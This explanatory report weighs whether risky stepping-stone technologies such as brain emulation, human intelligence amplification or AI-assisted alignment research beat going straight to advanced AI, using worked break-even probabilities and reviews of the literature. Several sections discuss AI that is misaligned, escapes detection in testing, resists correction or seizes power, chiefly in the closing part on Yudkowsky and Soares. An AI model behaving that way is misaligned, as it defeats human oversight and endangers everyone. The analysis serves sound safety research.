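# Whether to pursue a risky stepping-stone technology when the difficulty of AI alignment is uncertain

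## What is the choice, and where did the question come from?

Many researchers expect people to build machines far more capable than any human, and some of them fear that the first such machines will kill everyone or take control permanently. One response is to work on making those machines safe. Another is to first build a technology that is risky, but less so than very powerful AI, and that would leave the world better prepared for it. Proposals include copying human brains into computers, raising human intelligence, and using weaker AI to do safety research. Whether any of these is worth the danger depends largely on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, which nobody knows.

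### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes an early definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Nielsen adds that when a group aligns its own system, it does nothing about the systems its enemies build.

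Alignment difficulty is how much skill, time and knowledge it takes to align AI far more capable than people. At the easy end, today's researchers could do it with ordinary care and a few years' work. At the hard end, it would take generations, or better minds than any now alive. Because the true difficulty is uncertain, a person can only have a probability distribution, which spreads their confidence over the possibilities from easy to hard. Two people with different distributions can reasonably give opposite advice about the same stepping stone, even if they agree about everything else.

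Everyone in this debate wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defined as an event that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent tyranny would therefore probably count, even if billions of people lived under it. Success means reaching a world that either has advanced AI or is securely without it, with no existential catastrophe on the way.

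Risks of this size come in two kinds, state risk and step risk. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom. State risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the risk were 0.2% a year, an invented figure, the chance of disaster would be about 2% over a decade and about 9.5% over fifty years. Step risk comes from making a transition. If a transition carries a 10% chance of disaster, delaying it for a decade doesn't change that chance unless people use the time to make the transition safer.

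AI is the usual example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the danger as a spike when the first superintelligence appears. Total risk probably stops rising afterwards, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the superintelligence can prevent all other catastrophes. On this account, delaying superintelligence gives alignment researchers more time but also lets other risks accumulate.

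AI can also be a state risk once fairly dangerous AI already exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If both firms pause while that firm is above it, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

### What counts as a stepping stone

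In this report, a stepping stone is a technology that is dangerous in itself but safer than the final technology, and there is reason to expect better odds with the final technology after building it. Safe measures, such as writing better textbooks on alignment, pose no dilemma. A dangerous technology that didn't improve the later odds would only add risk. The stepping stone must also be less likely to cause a catastrophe than the direct route, which means building advanced AI without it. If the two were equally risky, even a perfectly safe final step would only make the total risk equal to that of the direct route.

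The three main candidates are these:

- Whole brain emulation, or "uploading", is a computer program that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would.
- Human intelligence amplification means raising people's cognitive ability well above today's range, by genetic or other means.
- Limited AI for alignment research is AI that is capable enough to help solve the problem but, its advocates hope, not capable enough to be the problem.

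Each of these technologies could do harm. Carl Shulman pointed out in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) that emulations could multiply extremely fast, run faster than people, and create successors more capable than themselves. Smarter people might speed up AI development. A research AI might itself be misaligned.

### Where the question came from

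The clearest early statement of the choice is from the computer engineer Wei Dai (2011), in *Some thoughts on singularity strategies*. Dai assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one aligned superintelligence, because without one either an unaligned superintelligence will arise or civilisation will eventually collapse. Dai argued that whether to push for AI directly, or for enhanced or uploaded people first, "depends heavily" on one's probability distribution over the difficulty of building aligned AI from scratch. In Dai's extreme example, if the job were known to need at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in pushing for AI first.

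Dai named another factor, the risk that people trying to build aligned AI accidentally build unaligned AI. Dai guessed that this risk follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases. Builders of low ability cannot make anything powerful, and builders of very high ability can presumably avoid the mistake. The dangerous ones are in between, and Dai suspected that present-day humans are among them. Dai offered this as an intuition, remarking that good formal tools for this sort of uncertainty did not exist. Much of what is unknown here is logical or philosophical (such as what a sound theory of alignment would look like), and one cannot estimate that by counting past cases.

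The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued for working on aligned AI directly, in an essay that Dai quoted in the discussion under the post. Yudkowsky argued that if AI is far harder than enhancing people, the enhanced people will arrive first anyway, and the work on aligned AI will have done no harm. But waiting for smarter people could be fatal if AI is easier, so deliberately avoiding work on aligned AI would help only in a small range of cases. Dai replied that unaligned AI might be about as hard as enhancement while aligned AI is much harder. In that case, trying to build aligned AI takes resources from enhancement and makes unaligned AI more likely to come first.

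Dai's reply seems right. Yudkowsky's argument compares AI with enhancement as though AI had a single level of difficulty, but the dispute is about how much harder it is to build an aligned system than a powerful one. However, the reply is conditional, and neither of them had measured that difference. The choice also may not arise if AI is far off. Dai thought that if AI were more than a century away, uploading or enhancement would probably arrive first without any special push.

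In the same year Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman put the question in a different form. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Salamon gave their talk at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and MIRI (2014) released the transcript. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon says that in an informal poll of workshop participants in 2009, the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The participants were self-selected, so their beliefs are weak evidence about emulation itself.

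The talk's more lasting contribution is its picture of the world's possible conditions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon divided these into unstable and stable ones. Business as usual is unstable because the world will leave it sooner or later. It can end in human extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI designs ever more capable AI) or a controlled one. Those four conditions are stable because a world that enters one stays there.

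On this view, emulation is like business as usual in that it can't last, however pleasant it might be. If human researchers can design advanced AI, simulated researchers can design it faster, so a world with emulations will move on to advanced AI unless research somehow stops for good. People could also edit the emulations, or copy one obedient person a million times, and either could push the world towards a bad outcome.

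Given this picture, the main question is whether a good stable state is more likely to be reached with or without the stepping stone. How safe life would be in the meantime matters only in part. Salamon thought the odds were probably better with emulation, partly because it could give a leading project much more working time for safety, and concluded that accelerating it was "at least worth investigating". By 2012 the small community working on AI risk was considering related questions. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an introduction to a series of strategy posts, lists several from a workshop, including how hard it is to create aligned AI and whether there is a safe way to do uploads.

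### Changing the order of arrival

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Progress in all three also speeds up AI that imitates the brain, so a funder who pays for emulation may get brain-like AI instead. This is an example of technology coupling, in which work on one technology also brings another closer.

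Differential technological development is the general idea that people can and should influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced it as an alternative to relying on bans. A watertight ban on a commercially valuable technology is probably unachievable when there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. But governments and funders have some power over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. They should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines should arrive before the biological weapons they protect against.

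Applying the idea to AI, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), because superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. The main exception he allowed was that the order might have to be reversed if it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. So a change of mind about the safest way to build superintelligence can be a reason to speed up a technology one had wanted to delay.

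Nielsen objects that it is often unclear which technologies reduce risk. For example, many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others have told him that they are obviously a threat. He also doubts that many people today would class work on superintelligence as beneficial, as Bostrom did in 2002.

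Nielsen gives only a partial answer. Existing technologies are often easy to classify, as with flame-retardant building materials. For the rest, he recommends repeated evaluation by independent people with different backgrounds, and he says he has no satisfying conclusion. Such evaluation is a reasonable way to run a funding programme, but it helps less with stepping stones. They are among the distant and contested technologies for which he finds the idea weakest, and they are by definition both dangerous and protective. Sorting them into good and bad technologies will not work, so one has to compare whole routes instead.

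### Pursue, hold off, or rule out

Someone who faces a possible stepping stone can pursue it, hold off, or rule it out. Dai leaned towards pursuing one by investing in ways to produce more people of extreme ability, while trying to delay all significant AI efforts until those people have grown up and can do the work.

Holding off means delaying the commitment while keeping the option open. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons why going slowly with a risky technology can help. People learn how dangerous it is, and they gain time to develop laws or technical fixes that would make it safer. But waiting can also be risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger by bringing solutions sooner or by making society rich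 enough to spend more on safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Holding off on a stepping stone such as emulation also does not mean holding off on AI, which other people may keep building in the meantime.

Someone can argue against pursuing a candidate technology while believing that the finished version would be good. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly give AI developers useful methods. It also argues that a research programme that makes any real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. The argument is serious, though the percentages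 are illustrative and do not come from data.

An emulation might be much safer than an AI of equal ability, but trying to build one could still bring unaligned AI closer. Even if the attempt succeeds, the transition to AI is still to come. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once one adds a second transition, from emulations to AI. Developing emulation first is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the transition to AI safer by enough to outweigh the risk it adds.

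How much safer a stepping-stone technology could make the step to AI depends on how hard alignment is. *Superintelligence 27* accordingly lists pessimism about humans' ability to solve the problem among the reasons for promoting emulation. If alignment is easy, the step to AI is already fairly safe, so there is little danger to remove. If alignment is so hard that even emulated or enhanced researchers would fail at it, the stepping stone adds its own danger and gains nothing, unless those researchers realize they would fail and stop, as Dai expected people of that ability to do.

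## When does a risky intermediate step beat going straight to advanced AI?

Wei Dai's point is that the choice depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and a few lines of arithmetic can make this more precise. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. It can still help identify which probabilities matter most, and which ones people probably disagree about when they disagree about a stepping stone.

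### The break-even condition

The simplest version needs three probabilities:

- p is the chance of success by the direct route.
- s is the chance of getting through the stepping stone safely, meaning that people develop it and live with it without an existential catastrophe.
- q is the chance of success afterwards, in a world that has the stepping stone and has survived it.

On the stepping-stone route both stages have to go right, so the chance of success is s × q. The stone is the better choice if

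s × q > p.

Dividing both sides by q gives s > p/q, so the largest risk worth taking with the stone is 1 − p/q.

An optimist who thinks the direct route has a 90% chance of success, and that safely developing the stepping stone first would raise it to 95%, should accept at most about a 5% risk of catastrophe from the stepping stone. A pessimist who puts the two chances at 10% and 30% should accept a risk of up to 67%. The pessimist can accept a technology that is more likely than not to end in catastrophe because they think the direct route has a 90% chance of failing.

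The acceptable risk depends on the ratio of p to q, so the gap between them can mislead. A five-point improvement justifies a risk of up to about 5% if it raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%, 9% if from 50% to 55%, and 33% if from 10% to 15%.

Bostrom applies a condition of the same form to superintelligence itself. In his simplest case, people now alive can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. As in the stepping-stone model, the acceptable risk depends on how bad the outlook is without taking it, though Bostrom compares years of life rather than chances of success.

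Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is also standard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and extinction risk, does this for transformative AI. In one of its scenarios, the chance of long-term survival is the chance that the AI is not misaligned from the start times the chance that it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. The paper then solves for the risk at which a planner would be indifferent between building the AI and not building it.

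### Is q really higher than p?

The condition is only as reliable as the estimate of q, and most of the argument for a stepping stone is that q is well above p. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) argues this for emulation. Unusually able and ethical researchers, if uploaded, could think much faster than anyone does now. They might still fail to build safe AI, but then ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed.

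This seems right about the best team, but q is the chance for the whole world, and other people will have the stepping stone too. Eth acknowledges that a world run on emulated labour might be far more competitive than ours, so that firms would treat safeguards as luxuries.

The same dispute arises over human intelligence amplification, where one author has argued both sides. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as building a working reactor is harder than piling up nuclear material that melts down. Because a fatal mistake with AI allows no second attempt, people have to get it right by thinking, which smarter people do better. On the other side, *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that speculative AI research is short of difficult new ideas, so extra intelligence would speed it up a great deal. Legwork and the time people take to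 absorb the danger hold back regulation more, so extra intelligence would speed it up less. If this difference is large enough, q is no higher than p, and even a perfectly safe stepping stone isn't worth having.

Neither argument yields a number, which matters most for pessimists. If p is 10%, the tolerable risk is 67% when q is 30%, 33% when q is 15%, and zero when q is 10%. Someone who would accept a very dangerous stepping stone is relying on the ratio of two small probabilities, and their estimate of that ratio could easily be off by a factor of two.

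Technical details can also change q a lot. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead whose emulations run a thousand times faster than people, which would give it four thousand years of working time for safety. A recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed. The same lead would then give at most about twenty years, which is still a lot of time but a much weaker reason to expect a large improvement.

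### Projects that never finish

The model so far leaves out the possibility that an attempt to build the stepping stone may fail, or that someone may build advanced AI first. A failed attempt can also do harm, for example by giving AI developers useful methods or by drawing money and people away from alignment research.

Let f be the chance that the project finishes in time, and let d be the amount by which an unfinished project lowers the direct route's chance of success. Pursuing the stone is then worthwhile if

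f × s × q + (1 − f) × (p − d) > p,

which rearranges to

f > d / (sq − p + d).

Suppose that p is 0.1, s is 0.9, q is 0.3 and d is 0.05. A finished project raises the chance of success from 10% to 27%, a gain of 17 points, and an unfinished one lowers it by 5 points. The project is therefore worth pursuing only if its chance of finishing is at least 5/22, or about 23%. If an unfinished project lowered the chance of success by only one point, a 6% chance of finishing would be enough. If it reduced the direct route's chance of success to zero, the project would need a 37% chance of finishing.

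Optimists should require a much higher chance of finishing. If p is 0.9, q is 0.95 and s is 0.98, a finished project gains about 3 points. If an unfinished one does the same 5 points of harm as before, the project needs at least a 62% chance of finishing.

People disagree sharply about d. The case against emulation research implies that d is large, whereas *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Both could be true, because the case against concerns programmes that make serious progress, and $100 million may not buy much progress. But a programme too small to do harm is probably also too small to finish. Since the condition depends on how f compares with d, halving both leaves the case for the programme roughly unchanged, at least when f is small.

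The memo also has a simple way to think about f. It predicts that emulation will arrive after human-level AI, so emulation could matter only if the world agreed to a long enough moratorium on further AI development. Suppose emulation takes 12 months to build once human-level AI can help, and the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing each month. If such moratoriums last 12 months on average, the chance that one outlasts the work is about 37%, which is above the 23% threshold in the earlier example. If they last six months on average, the chance is about 14%, which is below the threshold.

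A funder faces the narrower question of how much difference one more grant makes. The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That would raise the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapses by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the memo uses 0.3 as a more realistic figure. It also assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance of a moratorium if they are, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplied together, these figures give a risk reduction of about three in a million. The inputs are rough, and the memo calls them very stylised. Still, even if humanity would be better off with emulations first, paying for them now may achieve almost nothing.

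### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

The optimist and the pessimist above each assumed a single value of p. Most people are unsure, and the simplest way to represent this is with two possible worlds. In the easy world, today's researchers would probably manage alignment without the stepping stone. In the hard world, they would almost certainly fail, but people who had the stepping stone would have a reasonable chance. Suppose the stepping stone carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in both worlds, so s is 0.85.

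| | Direct route (p) | After the stone (q) | Stepping-stone route (s × q) | Effect of choosing the stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 95% | 97% | 82% | −13 points |
| Hard world | 5% | 40% | 34% | +29 points |

In the easy world the stone is a mistake, since it adds a 15% risk in order to remove a very small one. In the hard world it is a large improvement. The stone is the better bet overall if the hard world is likely enough for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. If h is the probability of the hard world, the condition is

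h > loss in the easy world / (loss in the easy world + gain in the hard world).

With unrounded figures this is 0.1255/0.4155, or about 30%.

A person can think that alignment is probably easy and still favour the stepping stone. Someone who thinks there is a 35% chance that alignment is hard should choose it, though it raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points. With the other numbers unchanged, someone who puts that chance at 20% should go directly to advanced AI. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, the direct route succeeds 50% of the time and the stepping-stone route 58%.

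The threshold rises quickly with the stepping stone's own risk. If that risk were 5% in both worlds, the stepping stone would be better whenever the hard world was more than 8% likely. If it were 30%, the threshold would be 54%. The chance of finishing matters as much. If the risk is 15% and an unfinished project makes the outcome two points worse in either world, the threshold is 35% when the project has an even chance of finishing and 74% when it has a one-in-ten chance. Someone would then have to be confident that they were in the hard world, not just worried about it, to justify the project with a one-in-ten chance.

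### When the stone is safe only if alignment is easy

The example assumed that the stepping stone is equally dangerous in both worlds, which is plausible for some candidates. Eth argues that a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even without much work on AI safety, because it would have the values of the person it copies. Its dangers would come largely from other sources. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), for example, argue that developing emulation openly would make it safer if people can keep the computers secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. Whether they can is a serious uncertainty, but it is mostly separate from how hard it is to align an AI.

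When the stepping stone is an AI that does alignment research, its risk is much harder to separate from the difficulty of alignment, because that AI must itself be aligned. If alignment is hard, the research AI is more likely to be misaligned, and people are less likely to notice.

Suppose s is 0.95 in the easy world and 0.15 in the hard one. In the easy world, the stepping-stone route then succeeds 92% of the time, so the loss shrinks from about 13 points to about 3. In the hard world, it succeeds only 6% of the time, and the gain falls from 29 points to 1. The threshold rises from 30% to 74%.

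Even a person who clears that threshold has little to gain. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is hard would expect this stepping stone to improve the odds by less than one percentage point, compared with about 25 points for the original one.

Below a certain level of safety the stone is never the better choice. In the hard world the direct route succeeds 5% of the time and q is 40%, so s has to exceed 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. If it doesn't, the stone makes things worse in both worlds, and no opinion about the difficulty of alignment can justify it. Just above that level the threshold is very sensitive:

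| Chance of getting through the stone safely in the hard world | How likely the hard world must be for the stone to be better |
|---|---|
| 10% | The stone is never better |
| 15% | 74% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 16% |

(In every row, s in the easy world is 0.95.)

Someone considering this kind of stepping stone should therefore spend most of their effort on working out how safe it would be if alignment turned out to be hard. An overall estimate of its safety can hide this. Using the figures above, a developer who thinks alignment is 75% likely to be easy could correctly say that a research AI is 75% likely to be safe. But nearly all of that probability comes from the case where alignment is easy and nobody needs the research AI.

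There is some evidence that safety measures fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examined which conditions would make each of a sample of alignment techniques fail. It recommends that researchers prefer techniques whose failures are as unrelated as possible to those of the leading ones, because several techniques offer much less protection than they seem to if the same conditions defeat them all. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, so it doesn't estimate how strong the connection is for any particular research AI. The same advice seems sensible for stepping stones. Other things being equal, it is better to choose one that would still be fairly safe if alignment is hard.

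### When alignment is close to impossible

The case for a stepping stone does not keep getting stronger as one becomes more pessimistic about alignment, because the stone also helps less when alignment is very hard. In a third world, alignment is so hard that p is zero and even people with the stone would succeed only 2% of the time. By the break-even condition, any risk short of certain catastrophe is acceptable, because the direct route is sure to fail. But the stone can raise the chance of success by at most two percentage points, and by only 1.7 if s is 0.85.

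The ratio of p to q determines only how much risk is tolerable. How much the effort is worth depends on the difference between s × q and p. For someone who gives the easy world a 10% chance and the hard world 90%, the original stone improves the odds by about 25 percentage points. If they move all of that 90% to the near-impossible world, the improvement falls to about 0.3 points. Someone who considers only the easy and near-impossible worlds would have to be 88% sure of the near-impossible one before the stone was better at all.

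Both confident optimism and extreme pessimism about alignment weaken the case for the intermediate step. The case is strongest for someone who thinks that today's people would fail at alignment but that better-equipped people would have a fair chance. Bostrom's view that pessimism favours emulation therefore holds only if the pessimism is not extreme.

Even someone who thinks alignment is hopeless could still have reason to take the risky step, because success, as defined here, includes a world that is securely without advanced AI. So q need not depend on solving alignment. *HIA and X-risk part 1* relies partly on this. It argues that if many people were obviously abler and better informed than today's AI researchers, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build advanced AI, it would be harder for anyone to keep building it. The author also expects that cures and inventions from smarter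 people would remove much of the motive for building AI. If these effects are real, q could be well above 2% even if alignment is hopeless. But the stepping stone would then be a way of making a ban last, and it should be compared with other ways of doing that.

### Holding off

Someone can also refuse both routes for now. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of the roughly one year they expected it to take otherwise.

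We can model waiting the same way as the stepping stone. Let v be the chance of getting through the wait without a catastrophe, and m the chance of success by the best route available afterward. Waiting is the best choice if v × m is greater than both p and s × q.

In the example of two worlds at even odds, the direct route succeeds 50% of the time and the stepping-stone route 58%. If a ten-year wait carries a risk of 1% a year, including the risk that somebody builds dangerous AI anyway, the chance of getting through it safely is about 90%. If ten years of ordinary research raised p from 95% to 97% in the easy world and from 5% to 15% in the hard one, waiting and then going directly would succeed 51% of the time, which is slightly better than going directly now but worse than taking the stepping stone now. If people also used the decade to cut the stepping stone's own risk from 15% to 5%,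 waiting and then taking it would succeed 59% of the time, making it the best of the four options by a small margin. With an annual risk of 2%, that figure would drop to 53%, and taking the stepping stone now would be better.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the choice of how long to wait as a trade-off between the danger of deploying superintelligence too soon and the other threats it could protect people from. The rule, as Bostrom summarises it, is to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If the background risk is 1% a year, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by more than 1% of its current value. In the hard world, waiting is worthwhile if it raises that chance from 5% to 6%, a proportional gain of a fifth. In the easy world, a rise from 95% to 95.5% is a gain of only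 about half a percent, which is too small to justify the wait.

The size of the background risk is disputed. Bostrom's 2014 book treats it as low compared with the risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei questions this because there are vast numbers of stars and no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so something must usually stop life from getting that far. If that obstacle lies in our future, it probably isn't AI that colonises space, since we would see that too. This suggests that other dangers deserve more weight, especially those that come before AI. It is a reason to be less relaxed about waiting, though not a strong one, because our ancestors may have already passed the obstacle, which could be the origin of life, for example.

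*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much waiting could reduce risk. It models a leading AI company in the last stretch before AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's main alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule with a delay of up to a year. Because its computing power has grown by then, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share and give much of the rest to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%.

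In the terms used above, a delay of at most a year would raise the chance of success from 25% to 92%. A stepping stone with more than an 8% risk of its own could not match that 92% chance, even if it made everything afterwards perfectly safe.

But the result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody knows whether it is. To keep the monthly risk below the model's limit, research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, using all of the company's computing power. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, which is too long. In practice, hard alignment largely means unproductive safety research. So waiting, like a research AI, is least useful if alignment is hard, which is when people most need help. But learning nothing during a pause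 is far less dangerous than running a misaligned machine.

Harder alignment therefore doesn't always justify a longer wait. Bostrom finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and that very slow progress also favours one because waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when progress is fairly slow but still real. He also finds that never launching is best in the corner case where the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. These results leave out future generations, and someone who cares about those generations would usually accept longer delays.

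The stepping stone can be pursued during a pause in AI. *New cause area*, an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification, calls such a pause the top priority but adds that the world will still need a way out of it in the long run. The essay's rough guess is that reaching the way out in 40 years rather than 50 would lower existential risk by about one percentage point. The two policies also help each other. In the emulation example, a 12-month project would have a 72% chance of finishing under a moratorium that lasted three years on average, compared with 37% under one that averaged a year. The project, in turn, gives people a reason to think the moratorium will achieve something.

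### What the model leaves out

The model counts only success and failure, but some successes are better than others. A planner who cares about how good the outcome is may tolerate a different amount of risk from one who only wants to avoid catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a more risk-averse planner accepts much less extinction risk. In some of the paper's cases, though, building AI makes future welfare infinite while welfare without it stays finite, so the planner prefers to build at any extinction risk below 100%. Such results come from the choice of welfare function, so they are a good reason not to rely on any single one.

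A risky intermediate step can cause harms that aren't counted in the chance of catastrophe. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning a brain would kill the person, at least temporarily, and training a cheaper copy might mean running an emulation through years of experience. Someone might refuse to do this even if it lowered the overall chance of catastrophe.

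The model also assumes that the plan is fixed at the start. In practice, people can learn how hard alignment is and change course, so any option that keeps others open is more valuable than the model implies. They may also learn from the stepping stone itself, and a careful estimate of q would include the chance that emulated or enhanced researchers decide to stop.

The model crudely represents a whole range of alignment difficulty with two worlds, and it requires a probability for each. Someone who has no confidence in those probabilities may want a different decision rule. The model also treats humanity as a single agent choosing one route, but p, s and q all depend on what other people do once one group has started.

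## How confident can anyone be about how hard alignment is?

In the worked example, the original stepping stone is worth its risk if the chance that alignment is hard is above 30%, and the research AI only if that chance is above 74%. Some informed people put the chance below 30% and others put it above 74%. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "hard".

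### What "hard" could mean

Alignment might just take a lot of work. More researchers or more years would then be enough, and a stepping-stone technology would be only one way to get them. Or alignment might require more ability than anyone has, as in Dai's example of the ten people with an IQ of 200, and hiring more ordinary researchers would then achieve little.

The risk also depends on how many attempts we get. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that a mistake with a steam engine broke the machine and at worst killed the driver, whereas a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. So even an engineering problem of ordinary difficulty could be fatal. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of getting alignment right on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. Its chance of succeeding is 97% if it can make up to five attempts, but 50% if it can't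 survive a single failure.

That calculation assumes the team can recognise a failure, which may be the hardest part. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, explains why in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When people can read what a system did and see that it went wrong, they can fix the fault and try again. A system smarter than they are may do things too complex for them to follow, with faults too subtle to catch. Extra labour then helps much less, because nobody can tell which new ideas work.

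### Scales from easy to impossible

Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, drew a well-known scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a question in theoretical computer science), to impossible. The scale mixes different kinds of difficulty. Apollo took far more work than the steam engine, but a government could pay for that work. P versus NP remains unsolved after decades of effort because nobody has had the right idea, and money doesn't reliably produce one.

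Hubinger thinks alignment is at the easier, steam-engine end of the scale if all that remains is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, and he expects people to manage that. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme. He doubts it is as hard as solving P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities into scenarios:

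- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

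The company considered a wide range of these possibilities plausible. It said it would assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

These scenarios don't match the worlds in the worked example. The intermediate scenario ranges from "medium-easy" problems, which people could solve by refining current methods, to "medium-hard" ones, where the best hope is to understand how the models work inside. Today's researchers would probably solve the medium-easy problems but might well fail to solve the medium-hard ones in time. Someone certain of the intermediate scenario therefore still doesn't know whether to want a stepping stone.

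More than three years later, Anthropic still describes alignment as "unsettled science" and supports a coordinated slowing of AI development. Among its alignment researchers, Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, while Hubinger is more worried. But they agree that current models are fairly well aligned, and that nobody yet knows how to align AI whose work people can't understand.

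### The case that alignment is very hard

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest current case that alignment is very hard in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even Mechanize Work's critical essay on unfalsifiable doom calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, sets out the central argument. Before a certain point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so people can test it safely. After that point, it could do either. Researchers have to align AI Before, but the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they can never test in advance because a failed test would be catastrophic.

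Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can seize power to testing whether a co-worker would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can watch him and throw him out, so his good conduct reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could instead try to trick an AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power. But an AI that they can fool is less capable than one that has a real chance, and the weapons it sees would be fake. A good enough theory of how AI minds work might let researchers predict the more capable AI's behavior from these tests, but the theory would also be untested on an AI that could really seize power.

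This explains why people might not notice a failure in time, but not why they should expect one. The book relies on a further argument for that, which Joe Carlsmith reconstructs in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The argument is that current training methods give an AI a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards, that people would find the world such an AI most wants worthless, and that a superintelligence could create that world.

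The gap between Before and After is real, but the weakest premise is that alignment will almost certainly fail to cross it. Good behaviour can carry over to new conditions to varying degrees, and we can't infer the gap's width from its existence. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try, but they say this takes strong predictive theories that AI research lacks.

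Lawfare's review adds that the book's thesis also depends on whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity and on what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, both of which are open questions. Someone could therefore agree that alignment is very hard and still doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### The replies

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future if people let it optimise the world without limit, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He thinks people should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, which he argues leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. An AI with alien motives might likewise be safe enough.

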